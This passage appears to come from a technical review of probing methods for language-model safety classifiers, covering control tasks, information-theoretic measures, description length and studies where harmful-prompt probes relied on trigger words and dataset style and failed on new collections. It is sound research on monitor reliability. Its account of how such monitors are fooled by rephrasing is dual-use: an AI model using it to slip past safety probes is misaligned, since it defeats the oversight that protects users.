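The projection was trained on the same trees and had the same number of weights for the untrained layer as for ELMo's first layer, so its flexibility can't explain the 17-point difference between them. It recovered 77.0 percent of the links from ELMo's first layer, but a baseline with no model recovered nearly half, and the untrained layer gave 11 points more than that baseline.

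Limiting the projection to 64 or 128 of the 1,024 dimensions barely reduced its performance. Researchers still use the method on large language models, as in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025).

The post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which accompanies the original paper, explains that a probe can't establish whether a model has learned grammar in general, only whether the model encodes it "in a manner extractable by my probe". The equivalent conclusion for a safety projection would be that this kind of projection can extract information about the safety labels from a model's vectors, and can extract less of it from an untrained model's vectors.

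### Should memorization count against a projection?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but object to how control tasks are built. In real language, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in other sentences. In the control task, it has the same tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes the real task difficult.

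They point out that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table with no trained weights. The table gives each word seen in training its tag from the training data and every other word the most common tag. If 3 percent of the words in the test sentences are new and the most common tag covers 13 percent of words, the table gets 97.4 percent right. Selectivity therefore compares accuracy on a subtle task with accuracy on a trivial one.

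This is a problem for safety prompts too. "How do I build ___ at home?" is harmless with a birdhouse and dangerous with a bomb, but a template-level control gives both prompts the same random label. Selectivity might then be low only because the random labels are easier to learn than the real ones. Shuffling the real labels within each template largely avoids this, because a template with both safe and unsafe labels still has both after the shuffle.

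Pimentel and colleagues also ask "why should we punish memorization?" People learn much of their language by memorizing it, especially vocabulary. Choosing the probe with the highest selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly. They recommend the most accurate probe, however complex, on information-theoretic grounds.

This is a good argument against using selectivity to choose a probe. Some knowledge of danger does have to be memorized, since a projection can't derive from general principles that sarin is a nerve agent. Someone who only wants to filter familiar kinds of prompts may not care whether the filter relies on memorized topics. But a claim that the model represents harm needs evidence against the simpler explanation that the projection has learned which topics or templates were usually unsafe. Control tasks are useful for testing that explanation, even if nobody uses them to choose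 the projection.

Pimentel and colleagues also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about what probes' mistakes show. Hewitt and Liang found that the network with a hidden layer often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural names, and that the linear probe did so less often. They suspect that the network combined separate clues about plurals and names that ELMo had not combined. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a more accurate probe is less likely to mislead overall. But the two probes' accuracies differ by only 0.1 points, so this example gives little support to either side.

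### Control accuracy also depends on the vectors

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, since no model was trained on the random tags. If so, a probe should do equally well on the control task with any model's vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), using GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

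| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Network probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

For all three methods, accuracy on the random tags was much lower with the untrained model than with the trained one. A probe has to tell words apart to learn a tag for each one, and the trained model's vectors make this easier. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the vectors.

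The third method trains a series of vectors that go in front of the sentence and lead GPT-2 to produce the tag itself, without a separate classifier. On the trained model, its selectivity is about 20 points, the lowest of the three methods, compared with 24 for the network probe and 41 for the linear one. The control task therefore makes it look the most prone to learning the task by itself. But the untrained baseline suggests it is the least prone, because its accuracy there is barely above the 12.6 percent that comes from always guessing the most common tag.

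Hewitt and Liang's results show that the vectors affect accuracy on random tags. The same linear probe scored 65.2 percent on ELMo's second layer, 71.2 percent on its first layer, and 75.7 percent on an untrained layer. They used these differences to interpret accuracy on the real tags, where the second layer was only slightly better than the untrained one (96.6 against 96.3 percent). Individual words are harder to recognize from the second layer, so a probe that does about as well there must rely more on other information. The small gap therefore doesn't show that the second layer represents nothing about parts of speech.

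The two papers differ on whether untrained networks make memorization easier or harder. Random tags were easier to learn from Hewitt and Liang's untrained layer than from ELMo, but harder from the untrained GPT-2 than from the trained one. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layer above them, while Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2. A paper that uses an untrained baseline should therefore state which parts were randomized.

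Selectivity is best for comparing safety projections trained on the same vectors. A projection could have lower selectivity on a larger model just because that model's vectors make templates easier to recognize. Comparisons between models should therefore report accuracy on both the safety task and the control task, not only the difference.

In the invented example, the projection got 90 percent on random template labels. A linear probe trained on the same vectors and labels would help explain why. If the probe also got about 90 percent, the templates would be easy to recognize from the original vectors. If the probe got only 60 percent, most of the projection's ability to learn templates would come from its flexibility.

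## How complex a projection may be

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a probe, a six-layer network with more than 12 million weights, to detect harmful prompts from the final layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. It reached F1 scores of 0.99, 0.83 and 0.84 on three datasets. They concluded that the model holds safety information "in linearly separable form", but they report no results for a linear probe. As with Saglam and colleagues' nonlinear detector, the probe's success doesn't show that a flat boundary would have worked.

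Many researchers prefer simple probes because a complex one can compute the answer itself. As an extreme example, an entire language model used as a "probe" on the letters of a prompt would detect harmful prompts very well, but nobody would conclude that the letters represent harm in an interesting way. Pimentel and colleagues advise using the most accurate probe, however complex, because they have a different view of what probing is for.

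### The argument for the strongest probe

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all prompts are unsafe, the uncertainty about a prompt's label is 1 bit. For Pimentel and colleagues, the aim of probing is to estimate mutual information, the amount by which a representation R reduces the uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, because it depends on the true probability of each label given each vector. But no probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new examples can be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information.

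Suppose the labels are balanced, a linear probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, and a network has a loss of 0.3 bits. The linear probe shows that the vectors contain at least 0.5 bits of information about the label, and the network shows that they contain at least 0.7. Both lower bounds are correct, but the second is closer to the full amount. If we want to estimate mutual information, a weak probe only makes the estimate worse.

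Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes the property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe that learns the task better gives a better estimate of how much information the representation contains about the property.

### Why a representation can't contain more than the text

The same theory leads to an awkward result. According to the data-processing inequality, applying a fixed function f to some data X can't increase the information about a label:

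I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X).

Anyone who has X can compute f(X), so f(X) can't reveal anything that X doesn't. A model computes its vectors from the text, so the vectors can't contain more information about safety than the text does.

A model's vectors normally contain the same amount of information as the sentence they represent, whatever the model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues assume that a model never gives two different sentences the same vectors, which is plausible because vectors can take far more values than there are sentences. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from its vectors. This is true even of an untrained network, as long as it gives every sentence its own vectors.

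Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the representations, and that looking for syntax in them is "nonsensical" if the goal is to measure mutual information.

The inequality applies to learned projections too. Once RepV's projector is trained, its 10 output numbers can't contain more information about a new plan's label than the 1,536 input numbers do. The projector's weights reflect what it learned from 400 labels, but they only determine how it rearranges the information in each embedding, which can make that information easier to use.

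Ease of extraction is therefore more useful to measure. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers who prefer simple probes have this in mind, but leave open how to define it. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough, because a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent practically any function.

### Gain over a word-level control

Pimentel and colleagues also proposed a replacement for control tasks. A *control function* c removes some of the information from a representation, and the *gain* is the information lost:

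gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

Their control function replaces a word's BERT vector, which depends on the sentence, with a fixed vector for that word from fastText, an older method. The gain then measures how much the rest of the sentence helps predict the word's part of speech. They trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

In part-of-speech labeling, BERT beat the word-level control, fastText, in only five of eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with the fastText vector and 0.23 bits with the BERT vector, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. In a harder task, labeling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT beat the control in all eleven languages, but by at most 12 percent of the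 total uncertainty.

A true gain can't be negative, because the fastText vector depends only on the word, and one could in principle work out the word from the BERT vector. The estimates were negative because the networks failed to extract information that was there. So even researchers who set out to measure total information, with the strongest probes they could train, partly measured how easy that information was to extract.

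For safety prompts, a control function could reduce each prompt to its word counts. The gain would then be the information from word order and context, such as whether a user who mentions explosives is asking how to make them or how to report them.

### Information that a given kind of probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefined information to account for the user's abilities. Their main example is an encrypted message intercepted from an enemy. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power would reveal them, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it.

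They first choose a set V of functions that the user can apply, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected loss that any function in V can achieve with the representation, and H_V(T) is the lowest without it. The *usable information* is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. For smaller sets, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

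A nonlinear projection can do the same. Suppose a model receives four equally common kinds of request: to give someone poison, to withhold someone's medicine, to give medicine, and to withhold poison. The first two are unsafe and the last two are safe. If the model represents the substance with one number (1 for medicine, −1 for poison) and the action with another (1 for giving, −1 for withholding), the requests again form the four corners of a square, with each label on one diagonal. The best linear classifier can only assign each request a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for safe requests and −1 for unsafe ones. This raises the linearly usable information to 1 bit, while the total information stays at 1 bit.

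*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations in general. If they encode a property in a highly nonlinear way, the total information about it can be high while the usable information is low. A claim that vectors contain safety information is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of classifier that can use that information.

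The choice of the set V depends on the claim. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that a probe meant to show what a model could use should have the same form as the part of the model that receives the vectors. They gave a probe the form of an attention head, which combines information from different words, and trained it to reconstruct parse trees. From BERT's seventh layer, it extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits per English sentence. A more restricted probe, similar to earlier structural probes, extracted at most 23 bits, so a probe can also be too simple.

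However, none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that closely resembled parse trees. The probe measured what such a component could extract, which is an upper limit on what it does extract.

By this principle, a linear probe suits the final layer of a language model, where the model itself uses a linear map to score possible next words. Khatri and colleagues used this layer. A linear classifier would also have been a meaningful test there, because they had tens of thousands of labelled prompts, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers. With that many prompts, a flat boundary could not have separated random labels.

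### Information beyond a baseline

Comparing a representation with a baseline can be misleading if the two contain different information. Suppose word counts identify the 80 percent of unsafe prompts that contain an obvious keyword, and a model's vectors identify only the 20 percent that don't. A probe on the vectors would do worse than one on the word counts, even though the vectors identify all the unsafe prompts that the word counts miss.

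Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B together with the representation R, and the other receives B together with a row of zeros. The difference between their performances estimates the *conditional usable information*:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

If a probe's loss is 0.6 bits with word counts alone and 0.35 bits with the model's vectors added, the vectors give this kind of probe 0.25 bits that the word counts don't.

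Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo, using its context-free word vectors as the baseline. When they subtracted the baseline's score in the usual way, the first layer had 0.20 bits of additional information about parts of speech and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between the layers came from losing information already in the word vectors.

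Hewitt and colleagues also reply to the argument from mutual information, which led Pimentel and colleagues to conclude that probing makes little sense. Giving every sentence its own arbitrary number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, yet BERT's vectors are clearly more useful. Hewitt and colleagues therefore conclude that probing shouldn't aim to measure mutual information. This is the better conclusion for safety projections, since their developers want to know how a model arranges information that the text already contains.

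### Description length

Usable information is the same whether a probe needs 50 labels or 50,000 to find the pattern. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that also accounts for how many labels the probe needs. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

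If Alice and Bob both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the *description length* must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

Alice could send the weights, but this is very expensive. Sending RepV's 197,000 weights at 8 bits each would take almost 1.6 million bits, when she could send the 400 labels directly in 400. The *variational code* reduces the cost by sending each weight only as precisely as necessary. It replaces each weight with a range of plausible values, described by a distribution β, and compares this with a distribution α agreed on in advance. The description length is

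KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where E is the average over weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far β is from α, in bits, and is the cost of the probe. Weights that can vary a lot without harming the predictions are cheap, and training can remove parts of the network that aren't worth their cost.

The *online code* avoids sending weights altogether. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random starting weights and a training procedure. She sends a first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, she uses it to send the next block, and they retrain it on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

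t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), summed from i = 1 to i = S − 1,

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples gives to the correct labels in the next block.

Suppose Alice has 400 balanced safe and unsafe labels:

| Block | Labels already sent | Labels in block | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 0.6 | 15 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |
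| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0.15 | 30 |

The total is 115 bits, compared with 400 for guessing. If she shuffled the labels first, the ones already sent would be practically no help in predicting the next block, and she would save nothing on average. She could need more than 400 bits, because sending a label takes 6.6 bits when she has predicted the wrong one with 99 percent confidence.

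The probe always predicts a block before training on it, so memorizing labels doesn't shorten the message. The online code therefore suits projections like RepV's, which may be able to fit any labels. With these block sizes, RepV's developers would have to train four projections, on 25, 50, 100 and 200 plans, which together take slightly less computation than their single training run on 400. With so few examples, their order can affect the result, so the developers should average over several random orders.

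### What description length adds to accuracy

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using a network with two hidden layers. The table gives the results for ELMo's word vectors and its first layer. Each figure for the real task is followed by the figure for random tags.

| | Accuracy | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
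| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |

For the first layer, accuracy on the real tags is only 5.6 points higher, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to send. For the word vectors, the network is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags still take far more bits to send. The variational code also reduced the network's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

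Description length was also more stable than accuracy. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of ten network designs, while description length never favored the random tags. Voita and Titov argue that researchers who used smaller probes or less training data were indirectly measuring the same thing, which is how strong the pattern in the data is.

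Even so, 515 kilobits is only about a tenth of the description length that guessing would give. Each word always gets the same random tag, so the network can learn the tags. A safety projection that recognizes templates could also get a short description length, so this measure needs a template-level control as much as accuracy does.

The result also depends on the amount of data. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two representations, a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong and the raw data. A suitable algorithm can work out the label perfectly from the raw data, given enough examples. The noisy copy has higher accuracy and a shorter description length when examples are few, but the raw data does better on both when there are many.

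They recommend plotting the loss against the number of labels. Accuracy corresponds to one point on this curve, description length to the area under it, and mutual information to its limit with unlimited data. They also propose choosing a target loss in advance and reporting how many labels a probe needs to reach it. In the example with Alice, reaching a target of 0.25 bits per label would take 100 labels. Their other measure, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the target, about 35 bits in this example.

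### Weighing accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) drops the earlier advice to pick the most accurate probe and proposes a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. The researchers train many probes of different complexity and keep those that no other probe beats on both measures. On a plot, these probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes how well a representation does across the whole range of complexity.

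Pimentel and colleagues show that aiming only for simplicity also leads to absurd results. When predicting parts of speech, the simplest probes do best with a representation that only identifies each word, because most words usually have the same part of speech. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, such representations and fastText beat BERT at every level of probe complexity. But BERT beat both on full English parse trees, which depend on the whole sentence, with a hypervolume of 0.57 compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for word identity. They conclude that easy tasks hide the differences between representations. The same is probably true of safety datasets in which a few keywords are enough to predict most of the labels.

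The frontier depends on how one measures complexity. For linear probes, "Pareto Probing" uses the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For networks, it shuffles the training labels and measures how many the probe can memorize. The paper also criticizes the variational code, because researchers can make almost any probe look simple by choosing a convenient distribution α.

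None of these measures fits a projection like RepV's perfectly. With two classes, a linear classifier needs only one direction, so its rank can't vary. Memorization may not distinguish the candidates either, because by Cover's formula a plain linear classifier may also fit any shuffled labels for RepV's 400 plans. So linear probes are not necessarily simple, and with few labels they need a penalty on large weights and a held-out test as much as networks do.

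### Adding nonlinear terms to a linear probe

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, made the comparison that Khatri and colleagues left out. They trained a linear probe on a language model's vectors to detect harmful prompts, then froze it and added quadratic terms, then cubic ones, and so on. For a vector z, the k-th stage adds

Σᵣ λᵣ (z·uᵣ)ᵏ

to the score, where training finds the directions uᵣ and the coefficients λᵣ. Quadratic terms are enough for the example with poison and medicine, because the product xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². Since the linear part never changes, any improvement comes from the added terms.

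On WildGuardMix, which has nearly 87,000 training prompts, including many disguised requests, the nonlinear terms raised accuracy by up to 10 percent over the linear probe. The 10 percent gain was for particular kinds of harm in some of the four models tested. It probably overstates the usual benefit, because it is the largest of many comparisons on a test set of 1,700 prompts. Oldfield and colleagues also found that applying the higher terms only when the linear probe's result was uncertain worked about as well as using the full polynomial, so the linear probe alone was enough for many of the prompts.

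### How to test whether a projector helps

Developers of a safety projection can train projectors of several sizes on increasing numbers of labels and plot each one's accuracy on the same held-out examples. The plot can also include the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the unprojected vectors, with the same labels and equally careful tuning, and the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. A second plot of the loss in bits would show differences in confidence that accuracy does not measure.

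The 400 additional plans from Yang and colleagues could serve as the held-out set for RepV. Repeating every combination with 20 random starts would take minutes.

Invented results for another projection might look like this:

| Training labels | Linear classifier | Nonlinear projector |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 74% |
| 400 | 89% | 90% |
| 6,400 | 91% | 97% |

With 50 labels, the projector overfits and does worse than a linear classifier. With 400, it is one point ahead, which could easily be luck if there are only 400 test examples. These two results alone would support the conclusion that a linear classifier could already separate safe from unsafe behavior, and that the projector mainly made the separation easier to see.

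Given a large enough test set, the six-point gain with 6,400 labels is real. It shows that the vectors contain information about the labels that the linear classifier didn't use. But the projector needed thousands of labels to find that information, so it learned much of what it does from them. A six-point lead with only 50 labels would have been better evidence that the vectors are organized in a way related to the labels, because it would have meant the nonlinear pattern was easy to learn.

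In either case, the gain would not show that the model represents safety. In the example with poison and medicine, the model represents the substance and the action separately, and only the projector combines them into "safe" and "unsafe". The same projector could combine two features of the wording that happen to predict the labels.

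## When the labels stand in for wording, source or format

A *confound* is a property that correlates with the label in the data and that a classifier can learn instead of the label. In the pictures of stars and moons, location was a confound. Held-out prompts from the same dataset usually have the same confounds as the training prompts, so a projection that learned only a confound can still do well on them and clearly beat a shuffled-label baseline.

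Confounds are common in safety research because researchers often take unsafe prompts from one collection and safe prompts from another, and the collections differ in authors, topics and format.

### Probes that failed on new collections

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that detect malicious prompts in seven language models. Each probe was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, trained on the last layer's vector for the last token of the prompt. The training data combined one collection of malicious prompts with one of ordinary requests. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

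They then tested the probes on collections not used in training. The ordinary requests for training came from Alpaca, and the malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The new collections were Dolly for ordinary requests, and HarmBench and AdvBench for malicious ones. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

| Model | Malicious prompts in training | Same collections | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
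|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-27b | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

Larger models did not solve the problem. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught fewer HarmBench prompts than probes on the 8-billion-parameter version.

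Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned superficial patterns, and ran several experiments to find out which. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases, on the same collections. Their accuracy on held-out prompts was 84 to 100 percent, and mostly above 95. High accuracy on these collections therefore doesn't show whether a probe detects harm or just vocabulary. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely processed the prompt, were already 94 to 98 percent accurate.

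Next, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and four collections, the probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of these harmless prompts correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of them correctly.

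The researchers also tested the probes on the safe half of XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of these questions. The researchers concluded that the probes rely mainly on trigger words and on phrasing typical of instructions.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports something similar for a probe that detects toxic language. A few features in the model's earliest layers, which respond to derogatory words, largely explain the probe's confidence. But derogatory words often make a text toxic, so relying on them is less clearly a mistake for this probe than for one that detects dangerous requests.

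### What near-zero accuracy can hide

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts that score above the probe's threshold. Suppose the malicious prompts in training score around 2, ordinary requests around −4, and HarmBench prompts around −1. With a threshold of 0, the probe misses nearly all of HarmBench, so its accuracy there is near 0. But it still scores nearly all of those prompts above the ordinary requests, so its AUC is near 1.

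Wang and colleagues report no AUC, but their accuracies put bounds on it. If r is the share of malicious prompts above the threshold and f is the share of ordinary requests above it, the AUC is at least r(1 − f), because any malicious prompt above the threshold outranks any ordinary request below it. The AUC is at most 1 − f(1 − r), because any ordinary request above the threshold outranks any malicious prompt below it.

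For the probe that flagged none of HarmBench, r is 0 and f, the share of Dolly requests it flagged, is 0.102, so its AUC for HarmBench against Dolly was between 0 and 0.90. For the Llama probe in the table, the range is 0.25 to 0.90. Both ranges include useless rankings and fairly good ones but exclude nearly perfect ones, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation.

### What the rewritten prompts show

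The rewritten prompts are better evidence, because each has the same structure as its harmful original. A probe that flags "How to make a bread" has clearly learned something besides harm. But the threshold hides differences in score here too. If almost every rewritten prompt scored lower than its original, the probe would be responding to harm to some extent, even if it flagged both versions. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the rewritten prompt scored lower.

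The probes could also fit most of the training data without learning about harm, since word counts alone nearly separated the collections. The experiment therefore shows what these probes learned from this data, but a probe trained on prompts whose wording doesn't predict the label might find information about harm in the same vectors.

The paraphrases are harder to interpret. GPT-4o may have moved the prompts closer to Alpaca's style, and the probe might then have classified them as harmless regardless of their content. Paraphrases of the harmful originals would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless versions. The table shows this gap for AdvBench and Llama-3.1-8B.

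| | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | nearly all flagged | not tested |
| Harmless content | 79% flagged | 4% flagged |

If the probe flagged most of the paraphrased harmful prompts, it would be responding to harm when the phrasing doesn't interfere, whereas a rate of about 4 percent would mean it was responding only to phrasing.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious. The models correctly classified 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and nearly all the ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the models can recognize harm but the probes don't use this ability. This is likely, but a model could also classify many of these prompts by their vocabulary. Asking the models about the rewritten prompts would have been a stronger test.

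### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much tests on familiar sources exaggerate accuracy. The study combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts, some of them ordinary requests and emails. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that the model processes).

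Fomin tested linear probes in two ways. Cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. A *leave-one-dataset-out test* trains a probe on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The table gives the AUC.

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
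|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop is between 8.0 and 16.5 points, much smaller than the collapse in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found. Even this may exaggerate how much worse the ranking gets, because Fomin pooled the scores of all left-out prompts before calculating the AUC, and each dataset's scores came from a different probe. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even if both rank their own prompts well.

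Fomin also tried a small nonlinear network on the Llama vectors. Its leave-one-dataset-out AUC was 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe, although its accuracy was only 1.7 points lower. Nonlinear projections may also do worse on new datasets, because they have at least as much freedom to learn the peculiarities of the training datasets.

Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing a prompt's dataset would often reveal its label. The dataset is also easy to recognize. Using the same Llama vectors, a classifier identified it 89 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing.

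Fomin nevertheless doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the drop. One experiment used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector down into many components, few of which are active at once. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the probe, 14 lost more than half their weight when some dataset was left out. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. In another experiment, Fomin removed from the vectors the 16 directions that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Information about the source therefore seems to overlap with information about attacks, which makes sense, since different datasets contain different kinds of attack.

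Leaving out one dataset may not be enough if a similar one remains in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, and Fomin found that their vectors are close together. When Fomin left out the whole category instead of one dataset, average accuracy on the two fell from 71 to 45 percent. Some of the benign datasets also shared prompts, so some benign test prompts had already appeared in training.

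### Ranking against a common pool of harmless prompts

Fomin's Llama probe flagged only 43 percent of HarmBench when HarmBench was left out of training. A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), shows how well a similar probe ranks the same prompts. David and Fomin ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and compared each benchmark's malicious prompts with the same pool of harmless ones.

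| Model | AUC on HarmBench | AUC on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.85 | 0.98 |

An AUC of 0.81 is far above chance, so a probe can miss most of HarmBench at the usual threshold and still rank its prompts fairly well. This fits with Fomin's results, where the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 on a probability scale. But the probes that failed on AdvBench are not directly comparable with those that succeeded, because Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one malicious collection, while David and Fomin used many, which probably helped too.

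David and Fomin also tested a simpler method. Using all but one of the attack sources, they subtracted the average harmless vector from the average malicious one, then scored the remaining source along the resulting direction. The AUC was 0.93 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen, but only 0.74 for Gemma. In Gemma, the directions for different sources were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18.

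They then added a short text after each prompt and took the vector at the end of that text. One version was an instruction to start the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. With this instruction, Gemma's AUC rose to 0.93, and the directions for different sources nearly lined up. But any added text raised the AUC to about this level, even the remark that the ocean covers most of the planet. The improvement therefore probably comes more from where in the text the vector is taken than from asking the model for a judgment.

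For trained probes, the content of the added text mattered more. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points, compared with adding no text.

| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The labels A and B have no meaning here, yet they improved the ranking about as much as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that the classification format improves the ranking, whatever the classes are called. They also argue that trigger words can't explain the gain, since the instruction with A and B contains none. But the prompts still contain trigger words, which the probes could be using, and the study has no text-only classifier for comparison. David and Fomin "make no claim that the probe reads ground-truth harmfulness".

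The malicious prompts come from collections of attacks, while the harmless pool draws on ordinary chat. If attack collections share a style, a probe can learn that style from the training datasets and use it to classify prompts from the held-out one. Leave-one-dataset-out tests would not reveal this confound, because they only expose confounds specific to one dataset.

### Matched pairs

*Matched pairs* can expose a shared style. Each pair has a safe and an unsafe prompt that are otherwise as similar as possible. XSTest contrasts the question about killing a Python process with "How can I kill a person?", so the label can't be inferred from the word "kill".

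Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The prompts fall into eight related groups, such as questions with ambiguous words and their unsafe counterparts. Tsatsos always held out a whole group, safe and unsafe prompts alike, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorizing that group's typical words.

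The probes had an AUC between 0.878 and 0.931 in four language models. Logistic regression on word counts reached 0.679 on the same splits, and on short strings of characters 0.728. Prompt length was useless, at 0.508. This is good evidence that linear probes can extract more than simple features of the wording. (By the data-processing inequality, a powerful enough text classifier could match them.)

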